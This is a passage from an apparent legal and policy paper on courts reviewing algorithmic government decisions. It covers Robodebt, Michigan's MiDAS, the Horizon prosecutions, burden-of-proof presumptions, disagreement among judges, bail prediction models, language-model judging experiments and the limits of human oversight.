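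The company in this case was private, but the same right applies to public bodies that make decisions of the kind covered by *SCHUFA*. It prevents an agency from ending the argument by claiming a trade secret. But a judge may have to assess technical material without hearing from the one party with a reason to attack it. A judge who understood as little as Abrahamson said her court did would probably miss most faults. Where the claimant has an expert, it seems better to let that expert see the material in confidence, as the New York court did.

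If a supplier still refuses to disclose how its algorithm works, the agency can stop using the product. Smith said in Houston that the remedy for a secret algorithm that violates due process is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". That remedy protects the supplier's property but gives it no right to have a public body act on results that nobody can check.

### Whether disclosure makes deference safe

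Full disclosure by an agency helps challengers find serious mistakes, but it may not be enough to make deference safe. Lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho exposed such mistakes once they had the right material, but they needed years, experts and a large group of clients. Winmill awarded the Idaho claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, with the case still unfinished. Spread over about 3,600 people in the program, that is roughly $111 each. One person who had lost $3,000 a year could not sensibly have spent $400,234 to get it back.

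Many people in the Idaho program could not have used the documents. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator, and a coordinator who helped with appeals testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Winmill therefore ordered the agency to ensure that each person had a competent representative before it confirmed a cut. Even for a well-represented claimant, the hearing officer could not change the budget and could only send the case back.

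Courts can reduce the cost by appointing an expert themselves, as the Vienna court did. US federal judges have this power but rarely use it. Caputo's dossier would also help, because the test results would be in the record before anyone sued.

A court can still defer on the substance after disclosure, and sometimes it should. In the AERIUS judgment, the Dutch Council of State required the government to disclose its assumptions but accepted its decision to use half of the pollution cut achieved by its own measures for new economic activity. That was a political choice about farming and nature, and publishing it let voters object. Houston's decision to judge teachers by test scores was also partly a policy choice, so there was a case for leaving it to the school board.

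It is riskier for a court to treat a person's chance to check the information as evidence that the result is right. The Wisconsin court came close to this when it relied on Loomis's opportunity to check his answers, since checking them could not have revealed a fault in the weights. A judge who reasoned the same way in Ruth's case would treat her accurate questionnaire as evidence for the 32 hours.

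Her tribunal could have tested the figure without an expert or the source code. It could have asked the agency to run the program twice, once as before and once counting her as needing full help with eating, and to show each step. The second run would have given 56 hours. If the program were a complex statistical model, the two runs would still show that the answer about eating mattered. But the tribunal would need test results for other tube-fed people to judge which figure was closer to the care she needed.

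## Who has to prove that the algorithm was right or wrong

Ruth's tribunal could have asked the agency to run its program a second time, but no rule required it to. If nobody asks, the evidence stays incomplete, and the burden of proof determines who loses. Suppose the tribunal members think that 32 hours and 56 hours are equally likely to be right. Ruth keeps her 56 hours if the agency has to justify the cut, but gets 32 if she has to show that the new figure is wrong. In the second case, the tribunal accepts the agency's figure without anyone considering whether the agency deserves deference.

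A presumption is something a court treats as true until someone produces evidence against it. An agency that relies on software benefits from the presumptions that the computer was working properly and that the officials who used it did their duty. Both are usually true, but they become unfair when only the agency has the evidence that could rebut them, because the person challenging the decision must then disprove a calculation she may be unable to see.

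Normally, a person who claims a benefit has to show that she qualifies, and a government that demands money from someone has to show that the money is owed. For formal hearings in US federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. But agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to demand money and left people to prove they owed nothing.

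### How averaging creates a debt

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If the annual figure looked too high and the person did not supply fortnightly details, the department's software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

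Suppose Mei earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$560 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| While Mei was claiming | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
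| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$560 | A$110 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,280 | A$1,430 |

The department paid Mei A$7,280, so the software gives her a debt of A$5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

The debt appears because averaging moves earnings from months when she was not claiming into months when she was. If she had claimed all year and her earnings had varied without ever being high enough to stop her benefit, averaging would not have created a false debt under this formula. The method therefore produced the worst errors for people who found or lost a job during the year, as many recipients of unemployment benefits do.

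To get rid of the debt, Mei would need payslips or bank statements, possibly from several years earlier and from an employer that had since closed. The department could legally demand payroll records from employers, but she could not. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes this as shifting the onus of proof from the agency to recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says some recipients never replied to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department treated their silence as a reason to use the average, although it made the average no more accurate.

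### Tribunal members who rejected the method

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members quickly recognised the problem. Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided social security appeals for decades, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Neither side has a formal burden of proof in the tribunal. But the Federal Court had held in *McDonald v. Director-General of Social Security* (1984) that when the evidence leaves a question open, the answer depends on what the statute requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of. The social security statute required a debt, so without evidence of one the government could not recover money, and recipients did not have to supply the missing evidence by finding their old payslips.

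The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court on a point of law. Instead it generally accepted its losses, corrected the debt of the person who had appealed and went on averaging other people's income. First-tier decisions did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the next recipient's lawyer was unlikely to know about them. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against a scheme whose savings the government had already budgeted for. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended later in 2017.

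Officials could hardly have missed the problem. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a short summary of the later inquiry, notes that the public was already heavily criticizing the scheme by the end of 2016. The department continued the scheme for nearly three more years.

Deanna Amato brought the case that ended it. The department had demanded A$2,754 from her, including a 10 percent penalty, and had taken her tax refund. After she sued, the department obtained her actual earnings and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. On 27 November the Federal Court declared the demand against Amato invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the money. The government consented to the orders, so the court did not have to write a reasoned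 judgment on averaging.

The orders in Amato put the burden of proof where the tribunal members had said it belonged, without any ruling on software. An official who divided an annual income by 26 on paper would have lacked the same evidence.

### What the Royal Commission found and what the scheme cost

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Several chapters of its 2023 report cover the people and bodies that might have stopped the scheme, including government lawyers, the tribunal and the Ombudsman. The commission found that officials had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not lawful. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

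One recommendation was to publish first-tier tribunal decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. Parliament included a similar duty in the statute for the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Publication makes it easier for later claimants to rely on an earlier claimant's win, but people who never appeal benefit only if the department is willing to apply the decision to them.

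In a first settlement in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Claimants reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission reported, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the compensation averages A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later for their money, more than a decade after Carney's 2017 ruling.

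### Michigan's error figures

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud as well as to calculate debts. Fraud normally requires proof that the person meant to deceive. But when a claim did not match wage records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and failing to answer it could lead to a finding of fraud by default.

Published error rates for the system range from 44 to 93 percent because they cover different cases.

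| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, covering part of the 53,633 findings then under scrutiny | 22,427 | 93 percent |
| Final review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Final review, started by computer and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |
| Final review, both groups together | 62,784 | 70 percent |

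The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The separate rates for the final review are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The combined rate of 70 percent is higher than the 64 percent given in some accounts of MiDAS.

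These percentages measure how often the state withdrew an accusation of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the person had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that only 5 percent of reversals involved no overpayment. The software was therefore often right about there being a discrepancy, but the state wrongly treated the discrepancy as proof of dishonesty.

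The error rate was lower when an investigator was involved, but 44 percent is still very high for an accusation of fraud. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped.

Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 cases in the final review. Another 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the combined total, had gone through the appeals process. Even perfect hearings could therefore have left most of the false accusations standing.

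### Cahoo and Bauserman

The people MiDAS had flagged brought two main lawsuits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and had found them guilty when they did not reply within ten days. The federal appeals court for the region held that, if this was true, officials had violated a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before losing property, so they could not use immunity to end that claim at such an early stage. Because the court assumed the allegations were true, it did not decide what each official had done or how accurate the software was.

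*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was about whether the state itself had to pay damages. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the deadline for suing ran from the day the state took someone's money or tax refund, not the day it sent a notice. In 2022 it held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn.

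Damages matter because they reduce what an agency gains by putting the burden of proof on the other side. If an agency risks only having to refund the few people who appeal, it can wrongly demand money from everyone at little cost. Michigan had refunded about $20.8 million after its own review, so the settlement roughly doubled the state's total cost.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

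The Post Office prosecutions are the best-known test of the English presumption that computers work correctly. Horizon was the accounting software used in post office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch, but bugs in the software could create shortfalls by themselves. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

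Until 1999, a statute required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, and Parliament agreed. The Commission said courts could rely instead on the common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", which also covered computers (quoted in Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020).

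The presumption that a computer was working properly can mislead a court even though most computers work most of the time, because prosecutors look only at branches with a shortfall. Suppose that software creates a false shortfall in 1 percent of 10,000 branches, and that someone steals from another 0.5 percent. The software gives the right balance in 99 percent of branches, but 100 of the 150 branches with a shortfall have an innocent subpostmaster.

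A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had that evidence. In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. The Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise.

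Some lawyers conclude that the presumption could have stayed if prosecutors had done their duty to disclose evidence. That is probably true of many of the cases. But the presumption made the failure to disclose easier to hide, because defendants needed some evidence of a fault to justify asking for the fault records, and that evidence was in the records.

### What followed the call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption in January. The consultation closed in April, and almost a year later members of the House of Lords were still asking what the government would do.

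Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in an amendment debated in March 2026. Her text, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also described a letter from her on practice abroad, including in Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

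Court rules may not be able to remove the presumption about computers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June and mostly in force from October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had been considering computer evidence. At its June meeting, the committee also accepted that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so removing it probably needs an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court, though rules could make prosecutors disclose more.

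The United States has no settled answer either. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to test the reliability of machine-generated evidence, but in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) it held the rule back for further study. Even if adopted, the rule would not bind most agency hearings, which do not have to follow the formal rules of evidence.

### What carries over from a criminal trial

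The Horizon defendants had more protection than someone who appeals against a benefit decision. The prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defense, and many defendants had lawyers. If an assumption about computers could lead to convictions despite these protections, it could certainly lead a tribunal to reject Ruth's appeal, when her only evidence is one letter from her doctor.

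The presumption may also apply outside the criminal courts. Baroness Kidron, who tried to change it in an earlier bill, describes it in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* as part of both civil and criminal law. British tribunals can usually depart from the formal rules of evidence, so they need the presumption less and can more easily ignore it. But a tribunal member who receives a printout and has no reason to doubt it will tend to make the same assumption.

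Horizon is only a partial guide to these cases, because the Post Office was accusing people of crimes and concealing what it knew, whereas an agency that cuts someone's hours of care may not know that its program is wrong. A presumption that the computer was working also covers only part of what can go wrong in a government decision. Robodebt's software divided annual incomes correctly, and Ruth's program followed the programmer's instructions. A court could accept that both computers were working and still ask the agency to prove that the calculation determined what the statute required the agency to determine.

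### The presumption of regularity

The judge in Ruth's case applied the presumption about officials, which only clear evidence can rebut under the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). In a case about an algorithm, a judge might presume that the agency has put all the relevant documents in the record, that someone tested the software as the agency says, and that the official who signed the decision considered it.

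The two presumptions can reinforce each other. The judge presumes that officials checked the program because they had a duty to, and then presumes that it worked because they had checked it, so nobody has to produce a test result.

Federal judges have recently become less willing to grant the government the presumption of regularity. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 in which the administration's conduct gave courts reason to withhold it. The collection shows that judges will withhold the presumption, but not how often, because it leaves out the thousands of ordinary cases in which they accept an agency's word without question.

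It also concerns officials' conduct rather than the quality of software. A judge who has caught a department misdescribing its own actions has good reason to ask for proof that it tested a model, but that does not help someone suing a different agency with a clean record. Courts would help that person more by limiting the presumption to what officials normally do and know. A judge can fairly presume that an official signed a letter on the right date, because that is a routine duty. But whether a contractor's model works for people with feeding tubes is a technical question, and a good official may know no more about it than the judge does.

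### Whether single cases can expose a fault in the system

Within two years of Robodebt's start, Carney and other tribunal members had found its fault by reviewing individual cases, using only the statute and the claimants' pay records. But their rulings had limited effect because each corrected only one debt, and the department could accept the loss without changing the scheme.

In Michigan, most cases never reached a hearing. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 people, 70 of them appeal, and 50 judges share the work. Most judges will see one or two such cases, months apart, and each will look like a dispute with a claimant who kept poor records. The agency has the least reason to look for a pattern, but it sees all 70 cases and may be the only party that could notice one if judges do not publish their decisions.

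In the Horizon trials, each defendant's case also seemed weaker because it stood alone. The turning point was *Bates v. Post Office*, a civil action by 555 claimants. Together, they could pay for experts and pursue the fault records, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then began to overturn convictions one by one or in small groups, but this was so slow that Parliament quashed the remaining convictions together in May 2024.

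Case-by-case review can expose a system-wide fault if the fault is visible in a single file and somebody is obliged to act on the ruling. For example, one person's file can show that an average was used in place of their fortnightly pay. But finding that a model is slightly too harsh on one group requires comparing many people. A tribunal could help by hearing similar appeals together, or by requiring an agency to say how often it has lost on the same point. Publishing decisions also helps, but mainly people whose lawyers read them.

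If a government keeps losing on the same point and neither appeals nor changes its practice, it has in effect given up its claim to the benefit of the doubt. A court could reasonably require it to prove that its method is right from then on. In Robodebt, this approach would have reversed the burden of proof during 2017, more than two years before *Amato*.

### Why some presumption is hard to avoid

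An agency cannot prove everything about its software in every case. If an engineer spent two hours on each of 200,000 claims, the work would take 400,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 200 people. Most of it would be pointless, because most claimants agree with the result. The old English rule created the same kind of pointless work by requiring prosecutors to produce evidence that a computer was working even when nobody had suggested otherwise. It also let defendants argue about faults that made no difference to the record.

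Delay and lax checking also do harm. During the pandemic, Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits on claims the agency should have flagged for review, according to an audit reported in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). An agency facing a surge of claims needs software to pick out the suspicious ones, and it cannot hold a hearing before each flag.

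This justifies a presumption for routine work, but it does not follow that the presumption should survive a challenge. A claimant could only have to point to something odd, such as a cut of 24 hours with no change in her health. The agency would then have to show how it reached the figure and why the method suits people like her. It has the code, the data and the staff, and it can reuse a test report or audit in every case that raises the same point. The claimant would still have to prove the facts she knows best, such as what she can do for herself.

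Chakrabarti's amendment works somewhat like this, since it requires proof of reliability only when somebody can reasonably challenge the evidence. That seems a good compromise for criminal trials, where the defendant is present and usually has a lawyer. It would be much less safe for debts and penalties that an agency imposes by letter. None of the 62,784 fraud findings in Michigan's final review had been appealed, and about 44,000 were wrong. An unchallenged finding would have passed the amendment's first test. When an agency wants to take money from someone who has not replied, it should need evidence of the debt, and of dishonesty if it alleges fraud, before the person has to prove anything.

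## How accurately algorithms, officials, and officials using algorithms decide

Michigan's reversal rates show how often one system was wrong, but not whether officials would have done better without it. A court needs that comparison to decide how much weight to give an algorithm's output, and whether to give it more when an official has approved it. Most of the evidence comes from asylum, disability benefits and bail, where many people decide similar cases and researchers can get the records.

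### How far officials disagree

Administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration hear appeals about disability benefits. Among the 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023, the share of cases decided in the claimant's favor ranged from 6 to 95 percent and averaged 57 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). One judge who allowed 91 percent of claims worked in the same office as another who allowed 21 percent.

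Some of this reflects different caseloads, although offices generally assign cases in rotation. The GAO tried to separate the judge's effect from other differences, such as the claimant's characteristics. It estimated that the allowance rate for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it, in a summary quoted by the policy analyst Andrew Biggs (2018).

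The SSA Office of the Inspector General concluded that an extreme allowance rate does not by itself indicate bad decisions. It examined the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of these judges, the agency's Appeals Council had agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed. But the Council, much like a court, asks only whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error. Two judges could decide the same claim in opposite ways and both pass that test, so the Council's agreement does not show that a decision was right.

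The best-known asylum figures come from *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by three law professors. Among Miami immigration judges who had heard at least 50 cases from Colombia, grant rates ran from 5 to 88 percent. In 2008 the GAO controlled for differences between applicants and found that in 14 of 19 immigration courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to succeed before the most generous judge as before the strictest. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reported judges' grant rates in San Francisco between 4.8 and 97.1 percent. TRAC, a research project that collects government data, has argued that the merits of the claims cannot explain such differences within a court.

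Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, dispute this picture. Two judges in the same court may sit in different years or receive different kinds of cases, such as those involving children, so Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with colleagues holding hearings on the same day. Among applications filed between 2007 and 2014, a judge's chance of granting asylum differed from a colleague's by an average of 21 percentage points in New York and 5.8 points in Los Angeles.

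Auerbach and Sobel also say that grant rates reveal little about how often judges would agree. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree about every case or about none. Since only one judge decides each case, the researchers had to estimate agreement. They put it at about 78 percent across the 16 busiest courts, with bounds of 63 and 88 percent. For the 78 percent estimate, they assumed that evidence missing from the data influences judges about as much as the recorded facts do.

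This finding helps correct the idea that asylum is a lottery, but judges will often agree by chance when most applications fail. The Los Angeles court granted 8.8 percent of applications. Two officials who each granted 8.8 percent at random would agree 84 percent of the time (0.088² + 0.912² ≈ 0.84). Auerbach and Sobel also counted withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed applications as "not granted", and judges formally denied only about 10 percent of the total. Their estimate may therefore overstate how often judges would agree about a contested claim. Even if judges agreed 78 percent of the time, two judges would reach different results in 22 cases out of 100.

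Individual judges' decisions also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. The cases and the government's policies changed too, so the judges' attitudes may explain only part of the increase.

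Disagreement on this scale weakens the argument that courts should defer to an official's conclusion as an expert measurement, because another expert might well have reached a different conclusion. Consistency alone doesn't justify preferring software, since Ruth's program would have given the same wrong number to everyone who gave the same answers she did.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

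Bail decisions make it easier to compare judges with an algorithm, because released defendants later either come to court or fail to. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases to predict the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the model and the judges officially had the same task. The researchers estimated that following the model could reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

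Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Something that happened in the courtroom but is not in the data may have led a judge to jail someone the model rated as safe. Leaving the jailed defendants out of the comparison would ignore any skill the judge showed in choosing whom to jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behavior after release is known, and have the model pick 10 of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose better than the strict judge. This comparison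 doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

This method can only estimate what would happen if a lenient judge became stricter. Estimating what would happen if courts released more people requires an assumption about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. The 41.9 percent figure also comes from a simulation, in which no real judge had to accept or reject the model's advice.

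Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. The results suggested that judges were relying on factors that did not help predict that behavior. A judge might, for instance, read a great deal into a defendant's manner when it is unrelated to whether he will return to court.

The missing outcomes are a bigger problem in benefits cases. An agency that refuses someone disability benefits rarely finds out whether that person could have worked. If investigators look only at claims that a fraud detector flags, they never learn about the fraud it missed, so the agency cannot know what share of fraud the detector catches. To find out, the agency would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, an approach similar to prospective benchmarking.

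A court can give substantial weight to a model's test results if the statute requires a prediction and someone later observed the outcome. It should be more cautious if the agency has only compared the model with past decisions, because these can be an unreliable standard, as the range from 6 percent to 95 percent among disability judges suggests.

### Language models in the judge's chair

More recent experiments have asked language models to apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported his conviction. The judges were swayed by sympathy, which was supposed to be irrelevant, and showed no reliable tendency to follow the precedent. GPT-4o, like a group of law students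 before it, followed the precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges overturned it.

A second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) used a more ordinary case about a car accident. A court had assessed a badly injured woman's non-economic losses at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge had to decide which law applied. GPT-5 gave the expected legal answer in all 200 runs, while 52 percent of 61 federal judges did.

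That gap probably exaggerates the judges' mistakes. Some had to apply a flexible standard from South Dakota, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allowed only one answer. The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the experiment's designers thought the law required it in 46 percent. A judge who avoided the limit may have misread the law or used the available discretion to compensate someone with terrible injuries. Posner and Saran point out that legal scholars have long disagreed about whether judges should do this.

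An average score can hide a serious fault. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed the law in 50 percent of runs. It was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under a simple Wyoming rule, possibly because it always favored the state where both people lived. A Wyoming claimant would have had no chance however many times the model was run, so a court should not treat 200 runs of one model like the opinions of 200 judges. It should ask for test results for the model version the agency used, on the kind of question the model had to answer.

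*Judge AI* also found that the wording of the task can affect a model's answers. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, its answers began to depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. An agency that changes its instructions to a model may need to retest it, even if the model has not changed.

Other tests have produced worse results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72 percent, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was among the best of these models. In *Silicon Formalism*, it tied for last, and newer reasoning models did much better. The Polish result is therefore a poor guide to current systems,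 though many agencies probably still run older ones.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) is the closest of these tests to a benefits decision. It compared how language models, physicians and psychologists decided whether people qualified for disability certification. The experts certified people slightly more often than the models did. Changing the order of the information or the type of photograph had no significant effect on either group, but both were inconsistent in how they translated a person's level of functioning into a decision about long-term assistance.

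In the two American experiments, the facts were already settled. Disability and asylum cases usually depend on disputed facts, such as how much pain someone is in or whether a frightened witness is telling the truth. A model's perfect score in choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law therefore gives a court little reason to trust the model's findings on disputed facts.

### When most of the people flagged are honest

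As in the Horizon example, a fraud detector can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
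| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged claims, or about 27 percent, are fraudulent. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of honest claims, but there are 49 times as many honest claims as fraudulent ones.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. The supplier could truthfully say that the detector is 95 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 percent accurate. A court should ask what share of the flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent.

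The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. If 20 percent of the claims were fraudulent, the same detector would flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 4,000 honest ones, so about 82 percent of its flags would be correct. An agency therefore cannot assume that a detector's flags will be correct as often across all claims as they were in a test on suspicious ones.

The flag is still useful because it raises the probability of fraud from 2 percent to 27 percent. That is a good reason for an official to look at the file, but not to stop a payment or impose a penalty before anyone has looked, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

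### What an official's check adds

Agencies usually answer such figures by saying that a person reviews the output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and other documents that rely on this safeguard. He found that most research up to about 2021 gave little reason to expect human review to work. People often followed bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

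Green thinks the task of checking a model's predictions is itself part of the problem, because judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Agencies often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

The best-known experiments with public officials seem to contradict him. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave people in the Netherlands advice about a personnel decision, along with evidence that conflicted with the advice. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and neither were the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment.

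The two findings are compatible. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a computer more than an expert, while many of the studies Green reviewed tested whether people follow a computer when it is wrong. Someone who accepts bad advice from computers and experts alike would show no automation bias in the Dutch experiments, but would still be a poor check on an algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among 904 members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just revealed that tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If that is right, the result may not hold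 in an agency that has had no such scandal. A court would need to know whether officials rejected the software's recommendations equally often for different groups.

### How often officials override and whether they should

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, is as poor a guide to the quality of their checking as the rate of agreement. Suppose officials review the 6,700 flagged claims and clear 2,680 people, an override rate of 40 percent. That leaves 4,020 people under suspicion. If the officials chose whom to clear at random, the share of fraudsters among those remaining is still 27 percent. If they cleared only honest people, it rises to about 45 percent.

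*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how good judges' overrides were in real bail decisions. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that officials must always follow the software would stop that 10 percent from improving on it, but reviewing courts that deferred to every override would leave many bad decisions in place.

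Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, but the staff overrode many of the errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites. They could compare the score with the caller's report and other records. Ruth's official had the questionnaire on her screen but did not have time to compare it properly with the score.

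After the immigration detention tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain someone, even though it was making them far more often. Their earlier agreement with the tool was therefore weak evidence that they had been checking it.

A recommendation can also influence an official without giving any new information. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions of risk had not. Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

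If this is right, a court that gave weight to the score, and then more weight because an official followed it, would be counting the same evidence twice.

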